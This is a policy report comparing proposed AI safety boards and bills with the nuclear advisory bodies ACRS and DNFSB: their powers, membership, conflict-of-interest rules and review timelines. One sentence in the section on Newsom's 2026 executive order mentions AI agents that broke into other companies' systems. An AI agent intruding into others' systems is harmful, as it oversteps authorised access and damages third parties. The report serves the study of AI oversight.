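# AI safety boards modelled on nuclear advisory committees: how they are designed and how to judge them

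## What a standing safety board is, and the proposals for AI

A standing safety board is a permanent group of experts who review the safety of a hazardous technology and are separate from the people who build it. A law or an executive order creates the board, so the industry under review cannot close it down. The United States has two long-lived examples, both nuclear. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) reviews plans for civilian reactors. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) oversees safety at the sites where the government makes and maintains nuclear weapons.

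Since 2023, legislators and researchers have proposed roughly similar bodies for artificial intelligence. These would review frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time (each bill defines the threshold differently), and the work of developers, the companies that train them. None of the proposals had become law by December 2026. California came closest in 2024, when the legislature passed a bill that included such a board, but the governor vetoed it.

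### Neighbouring institutions

Other institutions do parts of the same job, and AI bills often mix them. A licensing regulator decides who may operate. In the United States, nobody may run a civilian power reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and an operator who defies the Commission breaks the law. A safety board gives a judgement, but someone else usually makes the decision. Ignoring that judgement may have no consequences or serious ones, depending on the statute.

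A standing safety board works mostly before anything has gone wrong and, for a new reactor, before the plant exists, so it has to judge risk from designs, calculations and tests. An accident investigator, such as the National Transportation Safety Board, starts work after a crash and can use the wreckage and recordings as evidence.

Companies also set up their own ethics boards. These can include serious outside experts, but the company writes the board's terms and can end it whenever it likes. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it in early April.

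Private auditors are easily confused with safety boards, more so than other similar bodies, because several current bills rely on auditors where an earlier draft might have used a board. An auditor checks one company's practices under a contract, and the company normally chooses and pays the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. Some bills try to fix this with independent verification organizations, which are private assessors that need a government licence to check a developer's safety practices. The licence sets a minimum standard of competence but does not determine who chooses or pays the assessor.

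Auditing is also moving faster than legislation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### The two nuclear boards

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) grew out of panels of outside scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission on reactor hazards from 1947. Congress wrote the committee into the Atomic Energy Act in 1957, with a maximum of fifteen members. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now appoints the members and is the committee's host agency, meaning the department or commission that a board sits in or advises. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, which quotes the statute, the committee advises the Commission on the hazards of proposed or existing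 reactors and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate. It is independent of the NRC's staff and reports directly to the commissioners, who therefore have separate technical reviews from the staff and the committee before they decide on a reactor application. An executive order of May 2025 required the committee to cut its work to the statutory minimum, which still includes reviews of new reactors.

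Congress created the DNFSB in 1988 because the Department of Energy and its predecessors had for decades both run the nuclear weapons sites and judged whether their own plants were safe. The board has up to five members and is a separate agency, so the department it advises is its "host agency" only in a loose sense. It examines whether the department's protections for public health and safety are adequate and makes recommendations to the Secretary of Energy. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, the board oversees about 100 facilities at ten active sites, and no other federal agency provides independent oversight there.

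People who cite "the nuclear model" for AI tend to conflate the ACRS and the DNFSB, and a drafter should distinguish them. The ACRS is an adviser inside a licensing system. It matters because the NRC must decide each application with the committee's letter in front of it. Without a licensing decision, there is no obvious point at which anyone would need the committee's view. The DNFSB has no role in licensing. Congress placed it outside the Department of Energy, which both ran its nuclear facilities and judged their safety, and gave it the standing to say that the department had got something wrong.

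### Three questions and a scale of authority

The title of a body (board, office, institute, committee) is a poor guide to what it can do. Three questions are more useful.

The first question is what information the board can require others to show it, and by when. A board that sees only what a developer chooses to send can't review what the developer leaves out. A proposal may also give the right to information to a body other than the one that seems to need it. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create an AI Risk Board, but developers would give their models to the National Security Agency before release. The board would get information about cybersecurity threats.

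The second question is what the board may or must publish without anyone's consent. If a host agency can hold back a critical letter, the criticism may never reach Congress or the press.

The third is about authority, meaning what the law requires others to do after the board states its view. Authority has four levels.

A board at the lowest level only gives advice, which the recipient is free to reject. The ACRS is at this level, although the law requires the NRC to obtain the committee's review of reactor applications.

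The next feature is a response duty, which legally requires the recipient to accept or reject the board's advice in writing, with reasons, by a deadline. The Secretary of Energy has this duty for the DNFSB's recommendations. The Secretary can still reject a recommendation, but must put the rejection on record and defend it.

Binding standards are stronger still. The body writes or must approve rules that every developer has to follow, and developers that break them face penalties. The board proposed in California's 2024 bill came close to this level, because regulations under the bill needed its approval before taking effect.

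Stop power, the highest level, is the authority to forbid or halt the release or use of a model. The NRC has the equivalent power over reactors, but neither nuclear board does.

The scale measures legal obligation, which is only part of a board's influence. DNFSB officials told GAO that the Energy Department may take the board's technical correspondence less seriously when the board lacks its full five members. This could happen without any change in the statute. A higher level on the scale also doesn't always include the lower ones. The SAFE AI Act, a House draft of December 2026, would almost immediately give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to halt a model, while most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues.

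A bill can give a cabinet secretary the power to order a stop and let the Attorney General pursue daily fines, while the board itself can only advise. Readers can easily mistake these powers for the board's own. The clause that says who acts after the board does shows who holds them.

### The proposals

The table lists the main proposals and their status as of 5 December 2026. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the department's body for testing AI models and was formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

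| Proposal | Sponsors | Date | Body and host agency | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Scott Wiener | February 2024 | Board of Frontier Models, in the state's Government Operations Agency | Legislature passed it; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, S. 5616 | Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan | 19 December 2024 | AI Safety Review Office, Commerce Department | Lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025 |
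| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Hawley, Blumenthal | 29 September 2025 | Advanced AI Evaluation Program, Energy Department | In the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Secure A.I. Development Act, S. 5061 | Warner | 21 July 2026 | AI Risk Board, in NIST | In the Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI Safety Board bill | Warner, Schatz, Kim | 2026 | AI Safety Board | Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on 29 September 2026 |
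| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte, Franklin, Trahan and others; Trahan leads the revision | 23 July 2026; revised November 2026 | First version: private assurance under federal rules. Revision: a new regulator in the Commerce Department | Not passed in either version |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Outline, 19 November 2026 | CAISI, Commerce Department | Discussion draft out since 2 December 2026 |
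| MONITOR Act | Schiff | 3 December 2026 | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Newly announced |

Sen. Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act has the same short name as the House draft, but it deals with AI-generated sexual abuse imagery, not safety boards. It is part of the package described in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

Only three of the eight proposals (SB 1047, S. 5061 and the Warner, Schatz and Kim bill) would create a body called a board. The others would put the work in an office or a programme under a single official. For example, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would put an Under Secretary of Commerce, appointed by the President with the Senate's consent, in charge of the AI Safety Review Office. The Under Secretary would choose most of the staff and borrow others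 from agencies such as the Energy Department and the National Security Agency. The office would be a regulator that writes guidance, designs evaluations and reviews models before release. The bill is on the list because it was an early, bipartisan attempt to write expert review of frontier models into law.

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill is even less like a board. According to Legisletter's bill-tracking summary, *S. 2938*, the Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up a programme to test advanced systems for dangerous behaviour, and developers that refused to take part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the bill as a serious attempt at transparency and accountability in its statement *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. The bill has not advanced since Hawley introduced it. The Energy Department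 has deep technical staff and long experience with classified work, but it is in one respect an odd choice, because Congress decided in 1988 that the department could not be left to judge its own nuclear safety.

The FRONTIER Act began as the most industry-friendly of the federal bills. It would replace differing state rules with one national standard, with requirements that increase with the developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

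ARI objected that the private assurance market would take years to build while the bill would override state laws immediately, and that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. Lori Trahan's November revision largely meets those objections by adding a regulator with power to block a model and leaving stronger state laws in place. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the original, has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan has said the two are still talking.

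Most of the recent activity came in the two weeks before 5 December. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promised safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency authority over dangerous models in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). In the same release, Celeste Maloy, the Republican among them, spoke of bringing in "an outside set of eyes". The draft text followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day.

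Hashim and colleagues compared both with the revised FRONTIER Act and found that all three include a regulator in the Commerce Department, an evaluation regime, and government power to block a model. They differ in who does the testing and when permission is needed. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organizations, and MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues mention no separate panel of experts in any of the three. Maloy's outside reviewers would be government employees.

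S. 2938 and S. 5061 look unlikely to pass before the new year. Both went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on 29 September that Cruz's negotiations with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had stalled and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Cruz blocked the AI Safety Board bill the same day.

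The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse, as Romney's did two years earlier. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills under Democratic majorities. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the committee's top Democrat published her own plan for catastrophic AI risks in October. The bills in the table will soon have out-of-date numbers, but much of their language will probably return in new bills.

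### Whether any of them names a nuclear model

None of these proposals is known to name the ACRS or the DNFSB as its model. Sponsors who have said what they were copying named other models. The Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes the evaluations the Romney group wanted as "similar to CFIUS". CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, is a group of government departments that screens foreign purchases of American companies for national security threats.

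The Office of Sen. Mark Warner cited aviation, but only for the voluntary incident reporting system in S. 5061. Its summary of the bill does not mention the AI Risk Board. In the executive branch, the comparison has been with financial regulation. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a briefing by the law firm King & Spalding, cites reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed with industry a body like FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal supervision.

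The bills do mention nuclear matters, but for other reasons. SB 1047 lists nuclear weapons among the harms an AI model might help to cause. The Romney bill does the same, and it requires the new office to coordinate with several agencies, including the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department in charge of the weapons stockpile. The bill's drafters included that agency for its knowledge of weapons, not to borrow its system of safety review.

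The AI proposals resemble nuclear advisory committees in design, but unevenly. Warner's AI Risk Board is closest to the ACRS on paper. Both are expert panels attached to a federal agency, and both work under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs outside advice to the government and sets rules for public notice, records and open meetings. But the ACRS both reviews particular reactors and comments on standards, while Warner's Senate draft gives the AI Risk Board only something like the second job. The board would work out how to tell when a model's capabilities pose a serious risk, and would write best practices for developers. Its listed duties do not include reviewing particular models before release. The draft also reserves seats for experts from the developers themselves, which is in tension with the requirement that a board be separate from those who build the technology.

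Like the ACRS, SB 1047's board was a panel inside a government agency, but unlike the ACRS, it had a say over binding rules. It was not assigned individual models to review either. None of the proposals whose host agency is settled closely resembles the DNFSB, since each puts its new body inside an existing department. That may be reasonable because private companies build frontier models, so a Commerce Department official who reviews one is not reviewing the department's own work, the way Energy Department officials did before 1988.

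The federal bills don't combine an expert panel with a licensing decision, as the ACRS arrangement does. S. 5061 has a panel but no licensing decision for it to advise on, while the MONITOR Act has licensing but apparently no panel. A drafter who wanted the nuclear arrangement could start from the MONITOR Act and add a committee with the right to review each application before the regulator rules on it.

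## Who sits on the board: California's Board of Frontier Models and later drafts

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's 2024 bill SB 1047, first proposed a regulatory office called the Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. The bill had no board until June, when an Assembly committee added one above the division. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), passed at the end of August without the division. It kept the board, with nine seats and a narrower job.

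### From a division to a board

The division would have been an ordinary regulator. Developers would have sent it their safety protocols, a yearly certificate of compliance signed under penalty of perjury, and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours. The division would have published summaries of the certificates, advised the Attorney General on possible violations, written guidance and charged fees to cover its costs. Under Wiener's text, it would also have had to appoint a committee to advise the Governor on when an AI incident might justify a state of emergency.

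The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, explains that the committee wanted a board to supervise the division because the committee's amendments gave the division two more powers. From 2027 it would adjust the amount of computing power that brought a model under the law. It would also accredit the private auditors whose certificates developers would need from 2028 to release a model. The same office would then decide which companies the law covered and how strictly to enforce it.

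The June board had five members. The Governor would pick three (an academic, someone from industry and someone from the open-source community), subject to Senate confirmation, and each house of the legislature would pick one. The committee also moved the division from the Department of Technology to that department's parent, the Government Operations Agency.

So the board began as a check on a regulator's discretion. The committee hoped that a mix of viewpoints on the board would keep the division fair. It was not looking for a second technical opinion on particular models, like the ones the ACRS mainly gives on reactors. This largely explains why the final board had no models to review.

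The California Legislature's draft of 3 July kept the division under the board's direct supervision but replaced the pre-release certificate with a yearly audit. The August text split the division's work between the Attorney General, who would receive the compliance statements and incident reports, and the Government Operations Agency, which would write the rules. The board grew from five seats to nine. It would no longer have a division to supervise, but the agency's rules would need its approval.

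### The nine seats

The Governor would have filled five of the nine seats, subject to Senate confirmation. One was for a member of the open-source community, meaning people who release models for anyone to download and modify, and one was for a member of the AI industry. The other three were for an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, an expert in AI safety, and an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics with expertise in AI. The Senate Rules Committee would have chosen the last two members, and the bill set no qualifications for them.

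The three expert seats roughly match the bill's list of "critical harms", which covers mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and grave damage by a model acting with little human oversight. Matching seats to harms is a sensible method for other drafters to borrow, because once the law names the harms, it's easy to check whether anyone on the board understands each of them.

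Every member had to be free of outside influence and could not take instructions from anyone. Members could not hold a job incompatible with their duties. They also could not have a financial interest in an entity "subject to regulation by the board", either at appointment or during their term.

The last rule is hard to reconcile with the industry seat, because a researcher employed by a frontier developer has a financial interest in it. The seat would therefore have gone to someone from a company too small for the law to cover, or to someone who had left a large developer and sold the shares. Either could work, since the law covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train (or more than $10 million to fine-tune from such a model). But the board only approved rules that another body wrote and regulated no company itself, so a nominee's lawyer could have argued that the ban applied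 to no company. The bill also did not define "financial interest", leaving open whether a pension fund with shares in Google's parent company would disqualify someone. A better clause would cover any company regulated under the statute as a whole and set a minimum holding.

The board's independence from the state government was weaker than its independence from industry. Members would have served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, for at most eight consecutive years. The Governor, who appointed most of the board, could therefore have replaced a majority at any time. The Governor could also have appointed an executive officer to run the board, again with Senate confirmation, and dismissed that officer at will. The bill declared the board independent of the Department of Technology, which by August had no other role in the bill, but not of the Government Operations Agency, whose rules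 the board was meant to approve.

### What the board had to approve

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the agency had to issue three things:

- Regulations updating the computing thresholds. The bill started them at 10^26 operations for training a new model and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data.
- Binding requirements for the yearly audits that developers had to commission.
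- Guidance on how to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm.

Each of the three needed the board's approval to take effect. The audit rules and the guidance also had to be consistent with guidance from NIST and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). This gave California a federal minimum standard, which a new administration could change.

The strength of the board's right of approval depended on what would happen if it refused, and this varied between regulations. If no new threshold regulation was in place by the start of 2027, the original thresholds stayed in force, so a refusal would have had little effect. Refusing the first audit rules would have been more serious. Developers had to begin commissioning audits on 1 January 2026, a year before the rules were due, and without rules the auditors would have had only "best practices" to follow.

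The board had few other powers. The bill did not let it write or amend rules, although it could presumably have influenced drafts by threatening to refuse them. It had no right to see safety protocols, audit reports or incident reports, which were to go to the Attorney General. It could not examine a model, delay a release or take a developer to court. Only the legislature could change the $100 million floor. A board member who believed that a particular model was dangerous would have had no special formal standing to act on that belief.

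### The veto and the replies to it

In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected to the bill's scope and evidence, not to the board's design. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) summarises his main objection, that the bill would have applied stringent standards according to a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. Newsom added that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he would not accept a solution that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, 2025). He wrote that any framework had to keep pace with the technology.

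The California Chamber of Commerce had already made the complaint about size in June, when it told the Assembly committee that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications. The bill's supporters assumed that a sufficiently capable general model is dangerous in itself. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it matters little whether its developer sells it as a tutor or as a laboratory assistant. The supporters' position seems the stronger one for the harms SB 1047 listed, but it would be much weaker for harms such as biased hiring, which depend on how people use a system.

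Wiener replied that leading AI researchers had helped craft the bill and that it was absurd to call it unempirical. The committee's 2025 analysis adds a more general answer from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Acting early on thin evidence may produce useless rules, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared if AI capabilities advance suddenly.

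Only the demand to keep pace bears on the board, because the yearly threshold review was meant to meet it. The committee had argued in June 2024 that the regulator needed a way to raise or lower the threshold of 10^26 operations, since models trained with a tenth of that might one day be capable of critical harm, or models at that level might turn out to be harmless. Newsom gave this mechanism little credit in his message. But he had a point about small models, because the $100 million floor would have excluded cheap models however far the agency and the board lowered the computing threshold. The committee's staff had noticed the problem and left it to future legislation.

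Two years later, on 18 September 2026, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites AI agents that broke into other companies' systems and attempts to make bioweapons with AI products. It gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, including outside verifiers based inside the laboratories and a "kill switch" for frontier models. The order does not revive the board, though it does revive other parts of the bill he had vetoed, as Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

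### What the states enacted without a board

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of researchers, which reported in June 2025. That September he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish reports on new models, and report serious incidents. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill before it passed. One draft included yearly outside audits starting in 2030, but the enacted law has none.

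*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the relevant expertise, and then has government bodies check what they disclose. The report lists decisions that California still has to make, such as which companies the law should cover and how much detail a framework needs. SB 1047 would have sent rather similar questions to the agency and the board. SB 53 spreads the work across existing offices. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and the Attorney General enforces the law. The Department of Technology, from which SB 1047 had declared its board independent, reviews the definitions each year but can only recommend that the legislature change them.

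New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places oversight of large developers in a single new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The staff are civil servants under a department head, so the law needs no rules about seats. The department also has long experience of examining reluctant companies, and a new board would take years to build the same experience.

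Illinois relies on auditors under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law requires major developers to commission an independent audit every year, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need. Each audit report must name the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest. This requirement serves some of the same purpose as a board's membership clause, but the developer still hires the auditors.

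California came close to creating another expert body in 2026. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 proposed an Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, which would set standards for AI auditors and decide what qualified an auditor as an independent verification organization. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis from July, lists seven members:

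- two representatives of businesses that develop or deploy AI, one with more than 100 workers and one with fewer
- an academic with experience of AI safety research
- a representative of civil society
- a representative of workers' interests
- the president of the state's Board of Accountancy
- the Attorney General

The Governor would appoint the first five, and each of the two officials could send a deputy. Members would serve renewable four-year terms. Only one seat requires any knowledge of AI safety, so the members would be closer to a council of interested parties than to a panel of experts. The bill had a conflict-of-interest test for auditors, but the committee's summary lists none for the commissioners who would write the standards.

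Two objections from the July hearing apply to almost any board. Encode, an advocacy group, argued that the Governor should not control the appointments alone, and McNerney agreed to give the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The committee's staff took this objection seriously and suggested giving the commission more staff, or working groups to draft standards for it to adopt.

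Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors. By then, SB 813 seems to have no longer included the commission. The state's order of 18 September gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to write the criteria for verification organizations and does not mention a commission. If the commission was dropped, California's legislature has twice considered an expert body for AI, and both times an agency has ended up doing the work.

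### How the membership rules compare

The rules for the nuclear boards cover the same questions more briefly. Members of the ACRS serve four-year terms and elect their own chair. They work part-time, and federal conflict-of-interest law bars them from matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. In its calls for nominations, the NRC does not exclude people with ties to the nuclear industry, but it warns candidates that it will weigh how far those ties would limit their work, and that a new member may have to sell shares or give up contracts and grants.

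The DNFSB's rule is stricter. The President appoints its five members, with the Senate's consent, from respected experts in nuclear safety. They serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. No member may work for the Department of Energy or one of its contractors, or have a significant financial relationship with either.

Warner's AI Risk Board, proposed in a U.S. Senate draft, is the most open to industry. It would have no maximum size. The Secretaries of Commerce and the Treasury and the heads of NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would each choose at least one member. The Commerce Secretary would then add four kinds of outside experts: technical experts with no tie to a developer, technical experts with such a tie, people who design tests for AI models, and anyone else with useful knowledge. The draft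 joins the four with "and", which, read literally, would require each expert both to have a tie to a developer and to have none. A later draft should fix that. Members would serve for up to three years, renewable once, and would elect a chair for a single two-year term. Each member would need a Top Secret security clearance, and anyone who failed to get one would have to leave.

| Body | Members | Who appoints them | Term | Ties to industry |
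|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRS | Up to 15 | The NRC | 4 years | Allowed within limits; members may have to sell shares or give up contracts |
| DNFSB | 5 | President, with Senate consent | 5 years | No job or significant financial relationship with the Energy Department or its contractors |
| Board of Frontier Models (SB 1047) | 9 | Governor 5, Speaker 2, Senate Rules Committee 2 | At the appointer's pleasure, up to 8 years in a row | One industry seat, but no financial interest in a regulated entity |
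| Standards commission (SB 813, before the July amendments) | 7 | Governor 5; 2 sit by virtue of office | 4 years, renewable | Two seats for AI businesses |
| AI Risk Board (S. 5061) | No fixed number | Heads of five federal bodies; Commerce Secretary adds outside experts | Up to 3 years, renewable once | Developers' experts sit as members, with disclosure and recusal |

Who appoints a board's members matters as much as what qualifications they need. The NRC appoints the people who review its staff's work, and the statute does not stop it from choosing lenient reviewers. The President appoints both the DNFSB's members and the Secretary of Energy, although Senate confirmation and the limit on members from one party restrict who can join the board. SB 1047 divided its nine appointments among three offices, which is probably the best feature of its design, but it let each office dismiss its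 own appointees.

### Industry knowledge or independence

The argument for seating people from developers is that they know things nobody else does. Much of what matters about a frontier model, including how its developer trained it and which safeguards failed in testing, stays inside the company until release or permanently. This knowledge also goes out of date much faster than a reactor engineer's. Someone who left an AI laboratory two years ago has missed several generations of models. Nuclear boards can recruit from universities, national laboratories and the navy, which have trained reactor specialists for decades, but AI has no comparable pool of people who have built frontier systems and do not hold shares in a company that sells them.

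Newsom's advisers on his 2026 AI executive order show how hard it is to find people who have built frontier models but don't work for a frontier developer. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter, and three professors, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. All four have serious credentials in technology policy, and the announcement doesn't list any of them as working for a frontier developer. But none is known for building frontier models, and the group was to consult technical researchers during its work.

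The first argument for independence is financial. In June 2024 current and former employees of frontier companies wrote in an open letter that those companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and the Assembly committee opened its analysis of SB 1047 with the passage. Anthropic, itself a developer, has accepted the principle of independence for auditors. Its 2026 proposal for regulation, which the committee quotes in its SB 813 analysis, would require outside evaluators to have no financial interest in the company they evaluate. It would be odd to hold a board to a lower standard than the auditors beneath it.

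Warner's draft tries to have both through disclosure and recusal. Members must publish their relevant financial and employment relationships, report even the appearance of a conflict, and stay out of any discussion or vote from which they or their employer would "directly and materially benefit". This works well enough when a board judges one company's product, because that company's employee can sit out. But the AI Risk Board would mostly write practices for the whole industry, where the recusal rule is weaker. A lenient standard benefits every developer a little, so an employee could say of almost any vote that their employer's benefit was indirect.

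If a later draft gave the board individual models to review, recusal would work better. But the draft already allows closed sessions on proprietary business information, so board members employed by one developer could hear another developer's secrets, and that second developer would have good reason to hand over as little as possible. Recusals would also disrupt a small board more. A fifteen-member committee can carry on without three of its members, while a board of five would be down to two.

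The nuclear practice looks like the better starting point. A drafter could reserve the voting seats for people with no current stake in a developer, and define "stake" to include the large cloud companies that invest in developers and supply their computing power. Former employees could serve once they had sold their shares. As the committee's staff suggested for SB 813, current employees could give evidence and join working groups, but they would not vote. This board would have less inside knowledge, so it would need a legal right to see the developers' information.

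## Which systems are reviewed, and how long the review takes

A board of outside experts has limited time. ACRS members may work at most 130 days a year for the NRC, and the full committee meets about ten times a year. A drafter must therefore choose which systems the board will review and how long a developer must wait for the result.

### How the ACRS reviews a reactor

A company that wants to build a reactor applies to the NRC. Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, a study from Columbia University, describe what happens next:

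1. The NRC's staff check the application against the regulations and write a draft safety evaluation.
2. ACRS subcommittees, some of which cover a topic such as fuels and others a single design, go through the technical issues. They sometimes start before the staff have finished the draft.
3. The full committee meets, usually with at least part of the meeting open to the public, and sends the Commission a letter. The letter gives the committee's view of the reactor's safety and may recommend changes.
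4. The staff reply in writing. For each recommendation, they explain what they will change or why they think no change is necessary.
5. If the committee and the staff still disagree, the commissioners decide.
6. The staff publish a final safety evaluation. After a separate environmental review and up to two hearings, the commissioners can grant the licence.

The staff mostly check compliance, one rule at a time. The committee is not supposed to repeat that work, and looks instead at the whole plant and its main hazards. When it reviewed the Grand Gulf site in Mississippi, for example, it told the staff to be more explicit about explosions from transport accidents on the river. The staff asked the applicant for more analysis and added it to the final evaluation.

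### Which applications the law sends to the committee

Section 182b of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1957, requires the committee to review every application to build or operate a commercial power reactor. It also covers testing facilities and anything else the Commission refers to the committee. NRC regulations also require the committee to review standard reactor designs and licence renewals. The law sets no threshold of size or novelty for power reactors, so applicants know from the start that they will face a review.

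The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, at first read the 1957 law as also covering amendments to existing permits and licences, so a minor change to a plant's technical specifications could set off the full procedure. In 1961 congressional staff complained that applicants had to satisfy the Commission and then present the same material to the committee. Congress changed the law in 1962, and since then the committee has had to review an amendment only if the Commission thinks a review is advisable.

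The hearings on that change raised most of the arguments still made about the ACRS. Its chairman, Frank Gifford, said that the committee could not yet judge the consequences "even of comparatively small changes", though he did not want to examine every detail. Loren Olson, one of the commissioners, expected to keep sending the committee all the changes and let it sort them out informally. William Kennedy, a lawyer for General Electric, wanted the committee to decide whether to review any given application. He argued that if the staff made that choice, the committee would no longer be an effective check on them.

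### How much time and money the reviews take

Bowen and colleagues, including former NRC chair Meserve, looked at 16 licensing decisions since 2000. For each, they measured the time between the staff's draft evaluation and the committee's letter, and compared it with the total time from the NRC's acceptance of the application to its decision.

For eight combined licences, which let a company both build and operate a plant, the committee's review took an average of 2.5 of the 85 months of licensing, or 2.9 percent. For six early site permits, which approve a location in advance, it took an average of 2.4 months out of 45, or 5.3 percent. The share was highest, at 11.3 percent, for two construction permits, mainly because the NRC handled those applications unusually fast. These figures are the basis for the study's main finding that past reviews took about 3 to 11 percent of licensing time.

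The method gives close to a minimum estimate of the committee's share of the review time, because it leaves out the time the staff spend acting on the committee's letter. At Grand Gulf the share was between 16 and 24 percent, depending on how much of that follow-up is counted. For combined licences, counting all the time between the letter and the final evaluation would raise the share to about 8 percent. (This uses the study's eight individual figures, which average 4.3 months. The study gives their average as 10.9 months, which looks like an error.) But 8 percent would overstate the committee's share, since the staff often took just as long when the committee had recommended nothing.

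The method also leaves out work done before the draft is ready. The committee discussed NuScale's small reactor at 40 meetings between 2016 and 2020 and wrote 27 related reports. Meetings like these can run alongside the staff's review without delaying the licence, but the staff and the applicant still have to prepare for them.

The cost of a review is harder to determine, because the ACRS publishes only its total budget, which was between $5.4 million and $6.3 million in the four years the study covers. Dividing the budget by the number of reports gives $183,000 to $245,000 per report, but this average counts a short technical report the same as a complete reactor design. It also leaves out the hours that NRC staff and applicants spend on the reviews, which Bowen and colleagues think may cost as much as the committee or more. Nobody outside the NRC seems to have those numbers.

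### The case for narrower reviews

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, had argued three years earlier that the committee reviews too much. Its report, *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (Emche, Greenwald and colleagues, 2023), is based on interviews with more than 35 people, including current and former committee members, former commissioners and former NRC staff. Nearly all thought the committee could be valuable, but a majority wanted shorter reviews that kept to safety issues, particularly because they expected a wave of applications for new kinds of reactor.

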